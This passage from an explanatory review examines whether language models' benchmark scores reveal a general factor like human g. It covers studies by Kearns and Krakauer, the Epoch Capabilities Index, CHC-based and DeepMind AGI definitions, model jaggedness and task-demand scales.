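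The general factor has remained strong in later studies. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75 per cent of the variance. Every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on this factor. Kearns used 4,395 models and 19 sets of questions, with tasks ranging from spotting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the largest factor |
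|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of all variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of shared variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of all variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of all variance |

These percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's 72 per cent leaves out the part of each score that no factor explains. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which doesn't set aside measurement error or anything else specific to one test, so it gives higher figures. If three tests all correlate at 0.5, a general factor accounts for 50 per cent of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for 67 per cent.

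Even so, the factor explains more of the variance than human *g*, which typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent. This doesn't mean that models are more generally intelligent than people, because the percentage describes how test-takers differ, and models differ greatly. Psychologists would also find a very large general factor if they gave the same tests to four-year-olds and fourteen-year-olds and ignored their ages.

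### Size, release date and training data

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, so release date can raise the correlations between benchmarks, as age does between children's test scores. In Krakauer's data, a linear time trend explains between 47 and 72 per cent of the variance in each benchmark. Two benchmarks at the two ends of this range would correlate at about 0.58 even if they had nothing else in common.

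Krakauer removed the trend over time by comparing each model's score with the score expected for its release date, much as an IQ test compares a child with others of the same age. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first component fell from 90 to 77 per cent. Progress over time therefore inflates the general factor but doesn't fully explain it.

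Model size has a similar effect. On Kearns's 19 tasks, it explained between 12 and 52 per cent of the variance in scores. Controlling for it lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48.

Kearns goes further and calls the general factor an illusion, a proxy for model size. One factor dominated the basic analysis. When a new analysis included size and used S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, two large factors replaced it, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance, along with a third that had 14 per cent.

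Kearns's own results undermine this conclusion. A version with the curves but without size produced almost the same split, at 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so changing the curves was enough to break up the factor. All three factors in the new analysis are also related to size, so they probably correlate with one another. John Carroll's reply to Stephen Jay Gould applies here too, because an analyst can often extract a general factor from correlated factors.

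Kearns also hid the results of one task at a time and tried to predict the best scores on that task. On all 19 tasks, predictions from a model's other results had smaller errors than predictions from its size, so the other results contain a lot of information about ability that size alone does not. Kearns's new method had a lower average error than principal components (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

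If size fully explained the general factor, it might be the factor's cause. Similarly, if Arthur Jensen had been proved right about neural speed or efficiency, he would have explained *g* without showing it to be an illusion. Researchers can test for causes more directly in language models than psychologists can in people, because they can train two models that differ only in size and compare their scores. Kearns's study is observational, so it doesn't settle what causes what.

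Shared training data is another possible source. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If one developer uses more or better text than another, its model may improve at history, law and biology together, without any common reasoning process. This resembles Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, with pieces of text in place of small mental processes. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of a few originals. Kearns's 4,395 models use only 64 architectures, so they provide much less independent evidence than 4,395 people would.

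If developers improve every new model on the same popular tests, scores on those tests will correlate even if the skills they measure are unrelated. Developers also choose which models to release, so a model that does badly in private testing may never appear in the data.

### The choice of benchmarks

The ten benchmarks in the study of 156 models are standard measures of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. A strong factor may show that these benchmarks overlap, as Haznitrama and colleagues conclude. It can't show how models would do on kinds of tasks the battery leaves out.

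Their picture version of Raven's matrices is an example. Among people, Raven's has some of the highest loadings on *g*. Among the models, scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With ten models at most, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only weak evidence that the test works differently for models than for people. The average over all the tests in the study had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks.

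Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) similarly report in *On the Measure of a Model* that models that did better on the ARC-AGI puzzles did not necessarily do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This disagreement counts against treating either ranking as a measure of general intelligence, but it doesn't show which is wrong, since voters may reward an answer's style.

### Has the general factor started to fall?

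In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer argues that models have become less alike. From March 2023 to March 2024, when developers mostly built larger versions of the same kind of network, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores on five benchmarks, but from April to September 2024 it explained 77 per cent. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, as some developers concentrated on code and others on long chains of reasoning.

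Each of these periods contains only seven models. The second is also about half as long as the first, so its models probably differed less in overall ability. A narrower range of ability weakens correlations, as happens when researchers study only the applicants a company has hired. For a later period, with four models and four benchmarks, the share was 64 per cent. A second factor seemed to appear, but four models are too few to test it. Wherever Krakauer could compare the results with randomly shuffled data, only the first factor passed the test.

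Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the general component and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer infers that models gain some skills at the expense of others. However, the method itself produces most of this negative correlation. The five benchmarks count almost equally in the general component, so removing it leaves roughly each score's distance from the model's own average. Those distances add up to zero for each model, so with five equally variable benchmarks, their correlations have to average −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists.

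The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing code at 0.53. These correlations may be early signs of group factors like those in human test batteries, but the evidence comes from 19 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI also summarises benchmark results with one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It doesn't use factor analysis to ask how many dimensions the results have. It assumes one and estimates each model's position on it. The method comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to put people and test questions on the same scale. In its basic form,

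expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and *a* is 0.1. A model at 130 should then score 27 per cent, one at 150 should score 73 per cent, and one at 160 should score 88 per cent.

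Epoch estimates the capabilities and difficulties together, from all the results available. It can therefore compare two models that haven't taken the same benchmarks, provided that overlapping results from other models link them. This helps because early models score near zero on new benchmarks and new models get nearly full marks on old ones. A simple average of each model's available scores would mostly reflect which tests its developers had chosen.

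The ECI scale has no natural units, so Epoch set it by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores look like IQs, but a 20-point difference is the distance between these two models, not one and a third standard deviations in a human population, as it is for IQ.

The strong general factor in benchmark data makes Epoch's index a reasonable summary, but the index shares that factor's weaknesses. Its ranking depends on which benchmarks Epoch includes, and it can only give a model that is excellent at code and poor with images a single score somewhere in between.

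### AGI scores based on human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They based their test on the CHC model and gave ten domains equal weight, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes their scores of 27 per cent for GPT-4 and 57 per cent for GPT-5.

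The total scores don't show how uneven the models' abilities are. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), current models do well at reading and writing, mathematics and general knowledge but badly at speed and at storing long-term memories. Because the domains are weighted equally, strengths in some offset weaknesses in others. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in long-term memory would score 90 per cent, though it couldn't learn a new job from one week to the next.

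Reddy considers the approach a category error. The CHC model is based on people, who forget, can hold only a few items in mind and have bodies, while language models process long texts in parallel. Reddy attributes any general factor in models to their training data, their architecture, the wording of prompts and the way software splits text into tokens, and claims it has nothing in common with human *g*. Reddy presents this as a theorem but offers no proof, and the data are too inconsistent to support it.

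Kearns makes a more careful objection: researchers shouldn't import a complete theory of human abilities and expect it to fit AI systems. The best evidence for this is that Ilić and Gignac tried to fit separate CHC abilities to hundreds of models and failed. However, their benchmarks weren't designed to separate those abilities, so a better test battery might give a different result.

This evidence matters less if the CHC model is used only as a checklist. CHC provides a good list of human abilities to test a machine for, even if the machine's own abilities don't form the same groups. But the objection does apply when someone infers from a high score on one fluid-reasoning test that a machine has fluid reasoning in general, because that inference relies on correlations found in people.

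Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, propose a different checklist in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They draw on psychology and neuroscience to list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They treat speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

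Under the proposal, independent reviewers would check a large set of tasks, kept private so that a system can't have seen them in training. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The system's score for each of the ten faculties would be the percentage of these people it outperforms. A system above the median in every faculty would probably cope with many real situations, while a system below the median in any faculty would be likely to struggle in some.

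This approach avoids the problem of the 90 per cent score, because a strength in one faculty can't hide a weakness in another. It also goes back to a human norm group, which Legg and Hutter tried to do without. Burnell and colleagues haven't yet applied it to a real system, and they say good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are largely missing. They would test a system together with its built-in tools, and accept that its score would then depend on the software around the model.

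### Uneven profiles and a strong general factor

In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call today's leading models "jagged" because they reach expert level on many hard tasks but fail at some tasks that most people find simple. They propose measuring this unevenness directly, since it affects how safely and easily people can use a model. For example, a user who sees a model solve a difficult equation may wrongly trust it to count the chairs in a photograph.

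Jaggedness is compatible with a general factor that explains 75 per cent of the variance, because the factor describes how models differ from one another, while jaggedness describes how one model's strengths differ from a person's.

| | Equations | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 |
| Model B | 75 | 20 |
| Model C | 90 | 30 |

The two tests correlate perfectly across these models, so a single number is enough to rank them on both. Yet all three models do better than people on equations and far worse on photographs. So even if there is a general factor among models, a model's success on one test doesn't show that it would match people on another.

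Some evidence suggests that real models follow this pattern. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for several systems and found similar relative strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities. Planning actions, working out how to reach a goal, and understanding that hidden objects still exist were among the weakest. Two Gemini 3 models had the highest overall estimates.

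### Scales based on what a task requires

A system slightly better than every person gets the same percentile as one a thousand times better, and a system's percentile changes when the comparison group changes. Some researchers therefore want to measure ability by the difficulty of the tasks a system can do, as a high jumper is measured by the height of the bar.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard would stop calling the result intelligence and propose measuring generality instead. They first define generality as a system's average performance over a distribution of tasks. This has the same form as Υ, except that the tester chooses the weights instead of using 2^(−*K*). They then note that an average can hide important differences, and turn to a curve, proposed by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues in 2021, that shows how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty.

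Suppose that, out of six levels, one system succeeds at levels 1, 2 and 3, and another succeeds at levels 1, 4 and 6. Both succeed at half of the levels, but only the first succeeds at every level up to a threshold and fails above it. Dhar and colleagues measure generality as 1 divided by the spread of the successes around their average level, which gives about 0.71 for the first system and 0.28 for the second.

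By this formula, though, a system that succeeded at all six levels would score only 0.24, because its successes are spread over the whole range. The formula therefore makes sense only for comparing systems with about the same total success, and one needs a second number to measure how far their abilities reach.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues wrote 18 sets of rules for rating the demands of a question. Each set gives a scale from 0 to 5 or more for one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model applied the rules to about 16,000 questions, and the researchers tested 15 models on those questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half of the time. For example, a model that succeeds on 70 per cent of questions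 at level 3 and 30 per cent at level 4 has an ability of about 3.5.

That figure would stay the same if much better models appeared, whereas an IQ with updated norms would fall. The scales also help predict results on new tasks, because one can compare a question's demands with a model's abilities before running the test. This is closer to the predictive evidence psychologists expect than anything researchers have produced for Υ.

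Most questions require several abilities at once, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one was missing. The workplace study therefore assumes that the weakest required ability influences the result most. A system with excellent language may still fail a question that also requires an understanding of hidden objects. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory describes a similar bottleneck in people.

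Demand scales still depend on human judgement, because somebody has to decide which demands get a scale and what separates level 3 from level 4. If the raters judge difficulty by what people find hard, they may give a low rating to a task that is easy for a child and hard for a machine. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test avoided such judgements, but only for letter series.
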